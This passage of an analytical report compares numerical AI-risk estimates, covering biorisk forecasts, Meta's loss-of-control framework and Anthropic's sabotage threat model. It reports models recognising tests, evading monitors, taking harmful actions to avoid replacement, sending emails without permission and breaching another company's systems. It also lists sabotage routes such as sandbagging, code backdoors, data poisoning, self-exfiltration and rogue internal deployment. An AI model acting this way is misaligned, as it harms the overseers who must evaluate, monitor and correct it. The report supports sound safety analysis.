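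Six experts and five superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, reviewed the estimates and supplied their own. Their median annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% without the new AI to 0.6% with it, and their median for expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning before they answered, so their answers support the estimates less strongly than independent ones would. Individual answers varied so much that some reviewers' 90% ranges for the same input did not overlap. The six experts as a group gave a smaller increase in expected deaths, from 5,000 to 7,000.

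### Forecasts of the final number

Researchers can also ask people for the final probability directly, instead of estimating each input. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

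Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. If the experts meant what they said, they should have raised their forecasts to about 1.5% immediately.

A later survey suggests that forecasters did not do this. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, asked 77 people about the same laboratory trial of mid-2025 models and about the risk of an outbreak in 2028. The median forecast for the outbreak was again 0.3%, months after o3's result. The two surveys asked different people slightly different questions, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, it seems likely that either many people in the later survey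 had not heard about o3's result or forecasters care less about the virology test than the first survey implied.

The trial also gave Parry and colleagues a rare chance to check forecasts against an outcome. The median forecaster expected 27% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists had expected 40%, and superforecasters 16%. After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The median forecast for the laboratory tasks had been about five times too high, yet most forecasters barely changed their view of the danger. They may have thought that other inputs matter more, or may never have had a clear idea of how the laboratory result affected their forecast.

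Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland reported a much higher number in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). They questioned 272 experts about 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. Participants saw each other's anonymous answers between rounds and could revise their own. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 21% (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%) if governments and companies added no new safeguards, and at 12% with "pragmatic" safeguards.

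| Source | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Epidemic started by one to five people, more than 10,000 deaths | 0.15% a year, or about 1% if AI passes two tests |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Human-caused epidemic, more than 100,000 deaths, in 2028 | 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matches top virologists |
| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak, at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, in 2028 | 0.3% before the trial results, 0.2% after |
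| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks by 2030 | 21%, or 12% with pragmatic safeguards |

A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year, roughly 15 times the baseline forecast for an epidemic. Much of the gap comes from how Saeri and colleagues define a catastrophe: more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy and privacy. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars, so a few bad years of AI-aided fraud and ransomware might meet this definition even if no one died. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) nevertheless presented the finding as a 20% risk that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm on a scale of millions of deaths.

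The two epidemic surveys report medians, while Saeri and colleagues report averages, which a few very high answers can raise. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, so the choice between a median and an average would matter a lot. The MIT participants rated only risks in their own fields, and some had volunteered, which may have attracted people who were already concerned. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as real-world frequencies, and warn against adding up the figures for the 24 risks because the risks overlap.

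### False precision

An obvious objection to these numbers is that they make guesses look like measurements. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review, found that the evidence then available did not support the popular concerns about AI and biological weapons. AI models have improved a great deal since then, but some of the difficulty of measuring their effect comes from biology. At a January 2026 workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), experts pointed out that uncertain data, differences between environments and the role of tacit knowledge make it hard to measure how much AI helps, or even to set a credible baseline.

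Because these attacks are rare, we will also learn very little from experience about which estimate is right. If the true chance of an epidemic attack is 0.15% a year, the most likely result over the next 20 years is no attack, and the same is true if the chance is 1%. Righetti mentions earlier work on nuclear terrorism in which two researchers used similar models and reached vastly different conclusions.

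A simulation can also make an analyst overconfident, because its range of results includes only the uncertainty that someone thought to put in. If Anthropic had built a numerical model of its biological risk in February 2026, it would have left out the contractors who were using its AI without blocking classifiers, because the company had not thought of them, and the range would have looked just as thorough.

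Defenders of numerical estimates reply that the alternative is an unstated guess. A company that releases a model has in effect decided that the remaining risk is worth taking, whether or not it has calculated it. If it says only that the risk is "low", outsiders can't tell which assumption they disagree with. Murray and colleagues hope that publishing specific figures will let experts find where they differ. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier pilot, adds that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants.

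The comparison with nuclear power is only partly convincing, because engineers can count how often pumps and valves fail in tests, but nobody can test how many people would start an epidemic if they could. But the reply is right that written guesses are easier to correct. Anyone who doubts that AI would double people's willingness to attack can remove that assumption from Righetti's estimate and recalculate it, which is impossible with a policy that refers to "significant" help. The forecasters who overestimated AI's help in the laboratory could learn that they were wrong only because they had given a number.

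This argument applies best to measurable inputs. A better trial can correct the laboratory success rate, but the share of people who would try may always be a guess. It still seems better to publish the numbers, as long as they come with their inputs and ranges. The criticism would be fair if a report gave "about 1%" without the range up to 13%.

### Decisions the numbers can inform

The estimates are most useful when the same decision is right across most of their range. Suppose a safeguard costs $500 million a year and prevents a tenth of the deaths that AI would add in Righetti's main scenario. By his figures, it would be worth about $10 billion a year. Even if the true risk were a tenth of his estimate, the safeguard would be worth twice its cost. If it cost $5 billion a year, it would be a good investment by his estimate but a bad one at a tenth of it, so his estimate would be too uncertain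 to decide the matter. The calculation assumes that attackers can't switch to an AI model without the safeguard.

Forecasts can help to value safeguards in the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to imagine that AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. Their median forecast for the annual probability of an epidemic was 1.25% without new protections, and 0.4% if AI companies prevented jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. If each epidemic killed at least 100,000 people, that reduction would save at least 850 lives a year on average. The experts gave the 0.4% forecast for the two measures together, so it doesn't show how much either would achieve alone.

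Even if their totals are inaccurate, numerical models can also help researchers rank threats, as long as the gap between the threats' estimates is large compared with the uncertainty. They can also help researchers decide which input to measure next.

Numerical models are much less useful for deciding whether a particular AI model is safe to release. A rule that allowed release only if the annual chance of an epidemic stayed below 1% would be almost impossible to apply to an estimate that runs from 0.15% to 13%, and the developer would be tempted to choose inputs that gave the answer it wanted. SaferAI's results also compare a world where all attackers have AI with one where none do, so a developer can't use them to tell how much its own release would add to what attackers can already get elsewhere.

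Calculations also can't determine how much risk people should accept, because two people could agree on every input and still disagree about that. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of the US national security professionals surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global leadership in AI.

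## Meta's definition of loss of control by failed controls

Numerical models start from a harm that analysts can describe, such as an epidemic that kills 10,000 people. The harm from a loss of control is much harder to describe because it would depend on which AI system people had lost control of, what it could reach and what it did next. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (second version, published in April 2026) approaches the problem by identifying which of a developer's own controls would have to fail first. Meta adapted this from the method it uses for weapons and cyberattacks.

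### From outcomes to risk levels

Meta starts by naming the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, because these change less than the capabilities of any particular model. It then looks for threat scenarios that could cause each outcome and lists the "enabling capabilities" a model would need to contribute. Evaluators test for those capabilities, usually before safeguards are in place, and the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign a risk level.

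Meta requires an outcome to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. These criteria closely match four of OpenAI's five tests. Meta has no equivalent of the fifth, measurability, but the effect is similar, because Meta counts an outcome as plausible only if evaluators can simulate at least one scenario for it, and it sets aside dangers whose tests are too immature. Meta defines catastrophic effects as large, devastating and potentially irreversible, but sets no threshold in deaths or dollars.

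The "net new" criterion compares the world with one that has no general-purpose AI, so Meta doesn't need a baseline year. However, Meta defines the control group in an uplift study as people who can use existing resources, including AI models. A danger can therefore be on the list because AI as a whole makes it possible, even if a study of one new model finds little uplift over rival models that already help just as much.

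These two examples, one on software flaws and one on known weapons, show how the steps fit together.

| Step | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-days in popular software, causing large-scale casualties or significant financial loss | Known, medium-impact weapons become available to people with low or moderate skill |
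| Threat scenario | AI finds and exploits flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find, at much lower cost or in much less time | Small cells gain enough scientific ability to complete complex chemical or biological work |
| Enabling capabilities | Reliably finding and exploiting flaws in large, real programs | Graduate-level science, PhD-level proficiency in the relevant specialty, and the ability to explain it to non-experts |
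| Evidence of high risk | Working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software | Performance good enough to remove a bottleneck, for example by matching experts |

For cyberattacks, Meta begins with simple capture-the-flag puzzles and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model's success rate is below 75% in every category, Meta rates the risk "moderate or lower" and doesn't need to run harder tests. If the rate reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk "high" and holds back the planned release until it has run the harder tests.

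### "Substantially contribute" and "uniquely enable"

Meta rates a model "high" if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, meaning that the model would be a material factor in the outcome. A model "uniquely enables" a scenario if it is an essential controlling factor.

Suppose the fraud gang from the start of this report can choose among three equally good AI models. Whichever it uses will be a material factor in its success, because without AI each scammer can keep up only about twenty conversations. But none of the three is essential, because the gang could switch to another. If only unique contributions counted, all three developers could truthfully deny responsibility, and none would have to add safeguards.

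Meta's first version, from February 2025, used unique enablement as the main standard for the upper two risk levels. The second version mostly replaces it with substantial contribution, which should cover more models. It also softens the required responses, from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" at "critical" and from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" at "high". The two changes may be connected, since a company that expects more of its models to reach "high" has more reason to want a way to release them.

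Unique enablement still matters at the "critical" level. A model is critical if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or if releasing it could uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned form of release. The second case effectively rules out that form of release, because Meta may release the model only with safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". Meta would have to find a safer form of release or withhold the model.

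### Two controls in place of a list of harms

Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people lose, and can't feasibly regain, the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems that could have a significant real-world impact. Meta thinks many of the final harms are not reasonably foreseeable, so it doesn't try to list them. It found that many paths to disaster involve failures of the same few controls, and it concentrates on two of these controls: the ability to evaluate an AI system before deployment and the ability to monitor it in operation.

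Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covers the first model Meta assessed under the new framework, calls these controls "chokepoints". The idea resembles the kill chain, in which blocking any one step stops the attack because an intruder has to complete them all. But Meta claims only that many paths to a loss of control pass through these controls.

The main advantage is that evaluators can start testing now. They can check whether a monitor would catch a rogue AI system without first agreeing on whether it would attack a power grid or empty bank accounts. They can also find a weakness in the monitor years before any AI system can do either.

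However, these outcomes don't fit Meta's four criteria very well. A company that can no longer evaluate its models properly has not yet harmed anyone, and it might recover by delaying the next release until its evaluators catch up. Meta addresses this in a footnote by assuming that catastrophic harm would "eventually materialize" once an AI system stopped performing as intended. This is a strong assumption, because software often fails to perform as intended without causing a catastrophe. If a monitor fails for a weekend, the consequences depend on whether the unmonitored system was sorting customers' emails or running the company's servers.

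Because Meta leaves the size of the harm open, analysts also can't calculate expected harm or compare this danger with an epidemic. The approach can help a developer decide which monitor to repair first, but not how to divide money between monitors and better biological safeguards. This limitation seems acceptable when there is so little evidence on the subject, provided that nobody treats a good test result as an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

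### What evaluators can measure

Meta has two threat scenarios for each control. Evaluators first check whether a model has the minimum abilities a scenario requires. If it does, they run more realistic tests.

| Threat scenario | First check | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| AI development speeds up until new abilities appear faster than the company can evaluate them | Can the model consistently complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more? | Can it do the research work of a senior engineer at Meta, or is AI progress much faster than in the past? |
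| Behaviour in tests fails to predict behaviour in use | Can it change its performance on chosen tests when told to? | Can it recognise tests and adapt to them consistently, without detection? |
| The AI system disables or corrupts its monitors | Can it do a main task and a conflicting side task together, nearly as well as the main task alone? | Can it do both while disabling or corrupting a monitor, without detection? |
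| The AI system evades its monitors by adapting its behaviour | The same check | Can it do both while appearing to comply, without detection? |

For the first scenario, evaluators can measure engineering and research skill. Meta reports that Muse Spark solved 42.9% of a set of hard software tasks, against a reference point of about 50%. It won a medal in 15.8% of its attempts at machine-learning competitions, far below the reference point of 60%. It had 24 hours for each competition but used less than four on average.

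These tests don't measure how fast the evaluators work, which the scenario also depends on. Suppose a full evaluation takes six weeks and the company can run only one at a time. If AI-assisted research produces a better model every four weeks, the company will build 13 models a year and finish evaluating fewer than nine. A developer could track this by comparing the time an evaluation takes with the time between models. Meta points out that AI could also speed up the evaluations. If it does, evaluators might not fall behind when research gets faster.

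To test the second scenario, evaluators tell the model to answer questions on hazardous biology badly and questions on general knowledge normally, which shows whether it can underperform selectively. They then check whether it does so without instructions. Meta found insufficient evidence that Muse Spark did this on its own. But Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception and similar behaviour, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model it had examined before. In Meta's own tests, the model wrote that it suspected it was being evaluated in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks and 2.0% from internal ones. Meta found signs that this affected the model's behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities.

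Meta acknowledges that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone can't rule this out. Good results are therefore less reassuring for more capable models, the ones Meta most needs to evaluate reliably.

For the two monitoring scenarios, evaluators can measure how often the model completes both tasks, how much its performance on the main task drops, and how often a monitor detects the hidden task. Muse Spark struggled to pursue a hidden aim without doing its main task noticeably worse. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) found that the newer model was better at completing both tasks than the rival models tested. Monitors that read its chain of thought reduced its success rate to 6.8%. That rate depends on the monitors as well as the model, and it could rise if the chain of thought became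 less informative. Meta kept the model's loss-of-control rating at "moderate or lower".

Whether 6.8% is low enough depends on what happens when a monitor catches the model. If staff shut the model down after the first alarm, they will probably stop it before it succeeds. If the alarms go into a log that nobody reads, a model that makes 1,000 attempts will succeed about 68 times.

Meta also tests what a model tends to do, because a model may have a dangerous ability and seldom use it. One such test, Agentic Misalignment, casts the model as an AI agent that can take harmful actions to reach its goal or avoid replacement. Muse Spark took such actions in 47.7% of runs, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. The framework gives 50% as an example of an acceptable maximum, which is very lenient. Muse Spark may not have had to meet this limit, because it applies only to models that have passed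 certain capability checks. Meta announced the framework together with its report on Muse Spark, so it may already have known the model's score when it chose the limit.

Muse Spark 1.1 took harmful actions in 1.1% of runs, but Meta found that the model wrote about being in a test in roughly 79% of runs and behaved significantly differently in those runs than in the rest. Some of the improvement might therefore have come from the model recognising the test. Even if all the harmful actions were in the other 21% of runs, the rate there would be only about 5%, so the improvement is probably real unless the model often recognised the test without writing about it.

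### Containment and human oversight

Meta names two other controls that it doesn't yet use to set a risk level, because it considers the available tests too immature. One is containment, which would fail if an AI system copied its own weights out of the company or acquired computing power and money for itself. The other is people's capacity to oversee AI systems, which could fade gradually if staff relied on AI for supervision and lost the skills to understand or overrule it.

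Leaving out human oversight creates a considerable gap. Meta groups the paths to a loss of control into three kinds: undetected misalignment, rapid gains in capability, and the progressive erosion of oversight. Evaluation and monitoring address the first two fairly directly. But even a monitor that raises the right alarm every time is useless if nobody left at the company understands what the alarm means.

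The gap in containment soon mattered, when a Meta model broke into an unnamed company's systems during testing and altered them. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta disclosed the breach on 5 August, after similar incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1. An outside testing firm, Irregular, had made a configuration error that gave the model access to the public internet, and the model got in by exploiting a flaw in a third-party service. Irregular alerted Meta, which promised a full retrospective.

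Irregular said the incident did not involve "a sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". That distinction is reasonable, since a person had mistakenly left the way out open, which a test of the model's ability to escape would not have predicted. But the incident also shows a weakness in treating evaluation purely as a control, because the evaluation itself gave the model both the task of attacking something and the means to reach a real target. Meta had rated the same model "moderate or lower" for loss of control in July, and the breach doesn't strictly contradict that rating, because the rating didn't cover containment.

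### Degrees of lost control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, give the size of the harm a much larger role. They reviewed the literature and placed 12 scenarios on two scales: severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm. They then distinguished three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
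- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, as in human extinction.

The boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control comes from the level of economic damage at which US agencies treat an event as national. By that standard, the Muse Spark 1.1 breach was presumably a deviation. Under Meta's definition, it wasn't a loss of control, since there is no sign that people were unable to regain control. The graded approach makes it easier to learn from a small incident without calling it a catastrophe.

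The grades are still rough. Stix and colleagues use economic damage as a proxy for both severity and persistence, on scales they call arbitrary, and they don't estimate how likely any scenario is. They also leave out the gradual disempowerment of humanity because it is so uncertain.

Their practical advice differs from Meta's because they think researchers don't yet understand well enough which abilities and tendencies lead to a loss of control. They focus on three things that people can already change: where and for what purpose an organisation uses an AI system, what resources the system can reach, and what it has permission to do with them. For instance, an AI agent that writes a water company's weekly report needs to read the sensors but not to open the valves. The company can remove the agent's access to the valves today without knowing whether the agent would ever misuse it.

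This precaution would help even if a model had deceived its evaluators, so it complements Meta's tests. In the Muse Spark 1.1 case, it would have meant checking that the test had no route to the internet. But access also makes AI agents useful. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to give AI systems more access, until some have enough to cause a loss of control if they are misaligned or malfunction.

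The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote with Concordia AI and published in July 2025, instead uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for risks it considers intolerable. A developer can release a model routinely if it stays below the yellow line. Between the lines, the model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and beyond the red line the developer should suspend development or deployment. In a companion report on models of that time, the laboratory found that none had crossed a red line, but some reasoning models had crossed a yellow line for self-replication or for deception and scheming.

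Meta's first checks work somewhat like yellow lines, since a model that passes them gets closer scrutiny. The upper limits differ more, because Meta allows development of a "critical" model to continue with sufficient safeguards, while a red line requires development to stop. The red line is the clearer commitment, but it depends just as much on a test that can detect when a model has crossed it.

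### How outside assessors scored the earlier version

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Meta scored 22% overall. Its method of risk modelling scored 39%, the highest of the twelve and ahead of Anthropic's 21%.

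The 39% is a weighted average. Meta scored 50% on defining its method precisely, which counted for 70% of the total, 25% on prioritising severe and probable risks, and 0% on having a way to feed red-team findings back into its risk models. Its score for risk modelling as a whole, which also covers publishing the models and having outsiders validate them, was 41%. Stelling and colleagues assessed what the policies committed companies to do and did not check whether the companies did it.

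All of these scores are for Meta's earlier framework, and the second version addresses only some of the criticisms. It adds threat scenarios for loss of control, and it lists serious incidents and near misses among the reasons Meta might add a new risk. But Meta still doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, or set out a clear procedure for using red-team findings to update its threat models. It involves outside experts "where appropriate", which is weaker than independent validation. Meta also withholds the detailed steps of its scenarios, understandably, because they might help an attacker.

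The improvement is clearer in how Meta judges its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues had complained that Meta promised to reduce risk to "moderate" levels without defining them, and that no developer had set a measurable standard such as a maximum jailbreak success rate. Meta now gives an example for biology. On a test called BioTIER, a model whose risk is rated above "moderate or lower" should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when someone is trying to get around its safeguards. Outsiders can check those figures, but the 40% requirement would let up to 60% of attacks succeed. The deployed version of Muse Spark scored 98% when no one was trying to get around its safeguards, so it met the 80% requirement easily.

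The new version might score worse in one respect. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 50%, the joint highest score, for its policy of halting development if safeguards proved inadequate, but criticised the policy for applying only to models that "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Meta has now broadened that condition but replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations". It records the change openly in a log, which should help outsiders notice when a commitment gets weaker. The log gives no reason for the change, although Meta promises in the same document to justify each modification.

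## Anthropic's sabotage threat model and METR's review

Anthropic's sabotage threat model covers an AI system that already works inside an organisation and misuses its access there. This is narrower than Meta's definition of loss of control, which doesn't specify what an AI system would do once people had lost control of it. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report defines sabotage as a model autonomously exploiting, manipulating or tampering with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, the model might alter the results of AI safety research. Sabotage in this sense need not be deliberate, because the definition covers mistakes as well as the pursuit of dangerous goals.

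The threat model originated in a practice exercise for reports that Anthropic's safety policy might later require. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) applied it to the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025 and found the risk very low but not fully negligible.

### Why AI companies come first

Anthropic expects most of the danger to arise inside AI companies. These companies will probably be the first to give models powerful access, and they own the large computing clusters that a rogue model would need. Anthropic adds in its safety policy that a model in heavy use at an AI company might influence how the company trains later models and corrupt the evidence staff use to judge whether those models are safe. Anthropic thinks most of the remaining risk lies with governments, where a model could shape the information that reaches decision-makers.

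Anthropic considers serious harm from sabotage very unlikely if models can't reliably do complex technical work and people review what they produce, but highly plausible if models do the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. Claude Opus 4.6, the main subject of the February report, was somewhere between these two cases. It could do many tasks that take a specialist hours, though not reliably, and Anthropic used it in research, training and security, sometimes with no human operator.

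### Measuring severity indirectly

Anthropic measures the severity of sabotage by how much it raises the chance of a later catastrophe, because none of the outcomes in this threat model kills anyone directly. For example, a corrupted experiment might lead staff to trust a bad safeguard, but people would die only if a later disaster got past it. Anthropic gives priority to sabotage that could raise the chance of catastrophe by 50% or more in relative terms, and it counts a 50% rise as about half the expected harm of the catastrophe itself.

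Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected harm is 10,000 deaths a year. Sabotage that raises the chance by 50%, to 1.5 in 1,000, raises the expected harm to 15,000 deaths a year, so the sabotage accounts for 5,000 of them.

Sabotage would add those 5,000 expected deaths a year only if it succeeded. With only a 1% chance of success, the expected harm is 50 deaths a year. Successful sabotage adds about 420 expected deaths if staff find and repair the damage within a month, but 50,000 if nobody finds it for ten years. This difference helps explain why Anthropic's policy is concerned with sabotage that raises the odds of a catastrophe "irreversibly".

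This method lets an analyst compare sabotage with an epidemic, which Meta's approach doesn't allow. The comparison also holds if the analyst has misjudged the chance of the catastrophe. If the true chance is ten times higher, both figures rise tenfold and the ratio is still one half. The 50% figure is the weak point, because nobody has data on how much a corrupted safety experiment raises the chance of a disaster. Anthropic offers it only as an example, and if the real increase is 5%, the harm is a tenth as large.

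### Eight pathways

Anthropic lists eight ways sabotage could contribute to a catastrophe. For each, it estimates how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest act would be, and rates the factors that make success unlikely.

| Pathway | What the model would do | Misbehaviour needed | Protection from lack of motive | Protection from monitoring or review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
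| Diffuse sandbagging | Do poor work on safety research, many times over | Frequent, simple | Strong | Weak |
| Targeted sabotage | Tamper with a few important safety experiments or systems | Rare, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Code backdoors | Leave security holes that later models could use | Rare, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Data poisoning | Corrupt the training data of later models | Moderate on both counts | Strong | Moderate |
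| Self-exfiltration | Copy model weights out of the company and run them elsewhere | Rare, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Rogue internal deployment | Keep a copy running inside the company without the usual safeguards | Moderately frequent, complex | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotage at other AI developers | Do similar things at another company that uses the model | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Decision sabotage in governments | Steer important decisions through the information it provides | Frequent, moderately complex | Strong | Weak |

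Lack of motive protects best against pathways that need frequent misbehaviour, because a model would have to pursue the same aim in many separate conversations. Rogue internal deployment seems to be the least protected pathway. Anthropic rates none of the factors against it as strong, and one successful launch could have serious consequences. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed this pathway at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

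Anthropic doesn't think the list is complete. It argues that most other routes would run into the same obstacles, so a strong case against these eight should cover most of the risk.

### Two pathways in detail

In the sandbagging pathway, a model does bad work on purpose, such as writing faulty code, reporting false data or spending too long on unpromising ideas. Each act is easy, but to cause a catastrophe the model would have to do this very often without performing so badly at safety research that someone investigated.

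The main evidence against this is Anthropic's alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations of the model's behaviour, which found no goal that would lead to so much deliberate failure. Monitoring gives weak protection because deliberately poor work can look like ordinary poor work. Anthropic thinks sandbagging would be unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for a given experiment or safeguard, because staff still take part in every critical stage of the research. Even so, a safeguard planned for three months could take a year, and by then the company might have released several models that needed it.

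The case therefore depends heavily on the assessment, and an earlier exercise gives a reason to doubt it on this point. Anthropic instructed ten versions of an older model to behave oddly and had an automated audit look for the problem. The audit found seven. One of the three it missed was quietly underperforming at research, which is the behaviour that matters most here and which an investigator could mistake for a lack of skill. Anthropic has improved its methods since then, and one miss doesn't prove much.

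Self-exfiltration takes fewer steps, but they are much harder. The model would have to get its weights past Anthropic's security, find computers to run on, and pay for them or steal access. Opus 4.6 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, so Anthropic expects it would fail visibly much more often than it succeeded. Anthropic also expects that the model would probably reveal its plan in its written reasoning. The company limits how much data can leave its network, and it thinks its monitors would more likely than not detect a failed attempt.

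Anthropic adds that even a successful escape would probably do less damage than most of the other pathways, since the model might run out of money or break down. It also suggests that the benefit of catching a model trying to escape could outweigh the damage from an escape. That seems right only while the escaped model is not very capable. Several of these protections depend on the model being poor at long tasks, so they would all weaken if it got better at them.

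In February, Anthropic did not give each pathway its own risk level. It combined them into one rating, "very low but not negligible".

### What replaces motive

RAND's experts could assume that a crime syndicate wants money, but nobody can make a similar assumption about an AI model's goals. Anthropic therefore looks at what the model's training rewards, how the model behaves, and how hard it would be for the model to hide a consistent goal.

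A model might learn to seek power if its training rewarded it for gaining resources or influence. Anthropic argues that its training tasks are too narrow for that. To check, it gave Claude Opus 4.5 the code for its training environments and asked for a score from 0 to 100 on how likely each was to encourage power-seeking or attempts to change the wider world. The check failed to run on a few environments, and none of the others scored above 18. This is modest evidence, because one Claude model judged another's training, using a rubric that Anthropic wrote because it had no precise definition of "narrow".

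Anthropic worries more about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of completing the task. In earlier research, models that learned to do this also began to misbehave in other ways. Opus 4.6 did not reward hack significantly more than earlier models, although Anthropic had greatly increased the kind of training that can encourage it.

Opus 4.6's observed behaviour was mostly good, but the model was sometimes too eager. In rare cases it sent emails without permission in order to complete a task, and during internal trials it aggressively acquired login tokens. Anthropic attributes this to the simple goal of finishing assigned work, not to a hidden aim. It also argues that people had used earlier models so widely that a consistent bad goal would probably have produced warning signs, though this argument depends on the company's ability to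 notice them.

A model with a secret goal would have to conceal it in every test and every monitored conversation. Opus 4.6 got dates wrong and deleted files by accident, which suggests it was not careful enough to do this. Anthropic's researchers have also deliberately trained models to misbehave, and found it difficult to make one hide a consistent goal well. In one study, they needed intensive extra training to stop a model from readily confessing. But these models were weaker than Opus 4.6, and a more capable one might keep a secret better.

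These arguments apply less well to a model that behaves well almost everywhere and pursues a dangerous goal only in some unusual situation. Such a model can pass tests that don't recreate the situation without concealing anything. Anthropic accepts that its case is weaker here, and its assessment assumes that Opus 4.6 may have rare problems of this kind.

### The measurable parts

Some parts of the argument rest on numbers.

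| Measurement | Result in February 2026 | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding tool, that automated monitors check afterwards | At least 10% for most internal users | Whether the monitors work from end to end, which Anthropic had not tested; they also leave out some internal uses and all outside customers |
| SHADE-Arena, in which the model has to complete a hidden side task during ordinary work | 18% success when a monitor could read its reasoning, 16% when it had no written reasoning | How well a person would do, and how well the model would do after training for the task |
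| Audits of models that Anthropic had made misaligned | In two exercises, the methods identified all seven such models as worse behaved | Whether the same methods work on models as capable as Opus 4.6 |
| Staff survey on whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools | None of 16 thought so | Whether the staff were right |

The monitoring figure is more reassuring for frequent sabotage than for rare sabotage. If monitors check a random 10% of prompts and recognise every bad act they see, they have a 10% chance of catching a single act, a 65% chance of catching at least one of ten, and a 96% chance of catching at least one of 30. If they recognise only half of the bad acts they see, the chance of catching at least one of 30 falls to 79%. Sabotage could also be caught by employees, who report strange behaviour, or during the human review that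 code must pass before it enters shared systems. But Anthropic had put only modest effort into checking how reliable the employees' reports were.

Anthropic concludes from SHADE-Arena that a model with this level of skill and a real hidden goal would be "overwhelmingly likely to be caught". The test doesn't fully support this conclusion. The model presumably failed some attempts because it couldn't complete the task, and such a failure need not alert anyone.

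The survey is also weak evidence, because even if its 16 respondents were a random sample, up to 17% of all staff could have held the opposite view, at 95% confidence. The respondents estimated that the model raised their productivity by 152% on average. In a separate test, Opus 4.6 made a piece of code run 427 times as fast, well above the 300-fold mark that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of expert work. It used new supporting software that more than doubled its usual result, so some of its apparent limits came from its tools.

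The February report also lists findings that would cast doubt on its conclusions. One is that a new model fails a sabotage test less than half as often as Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 failed SHADE-Arena 82% of the time, so the new model would have to succeed more than 59% of the time to meet this condition, which seems too high a threshold for an early warning.

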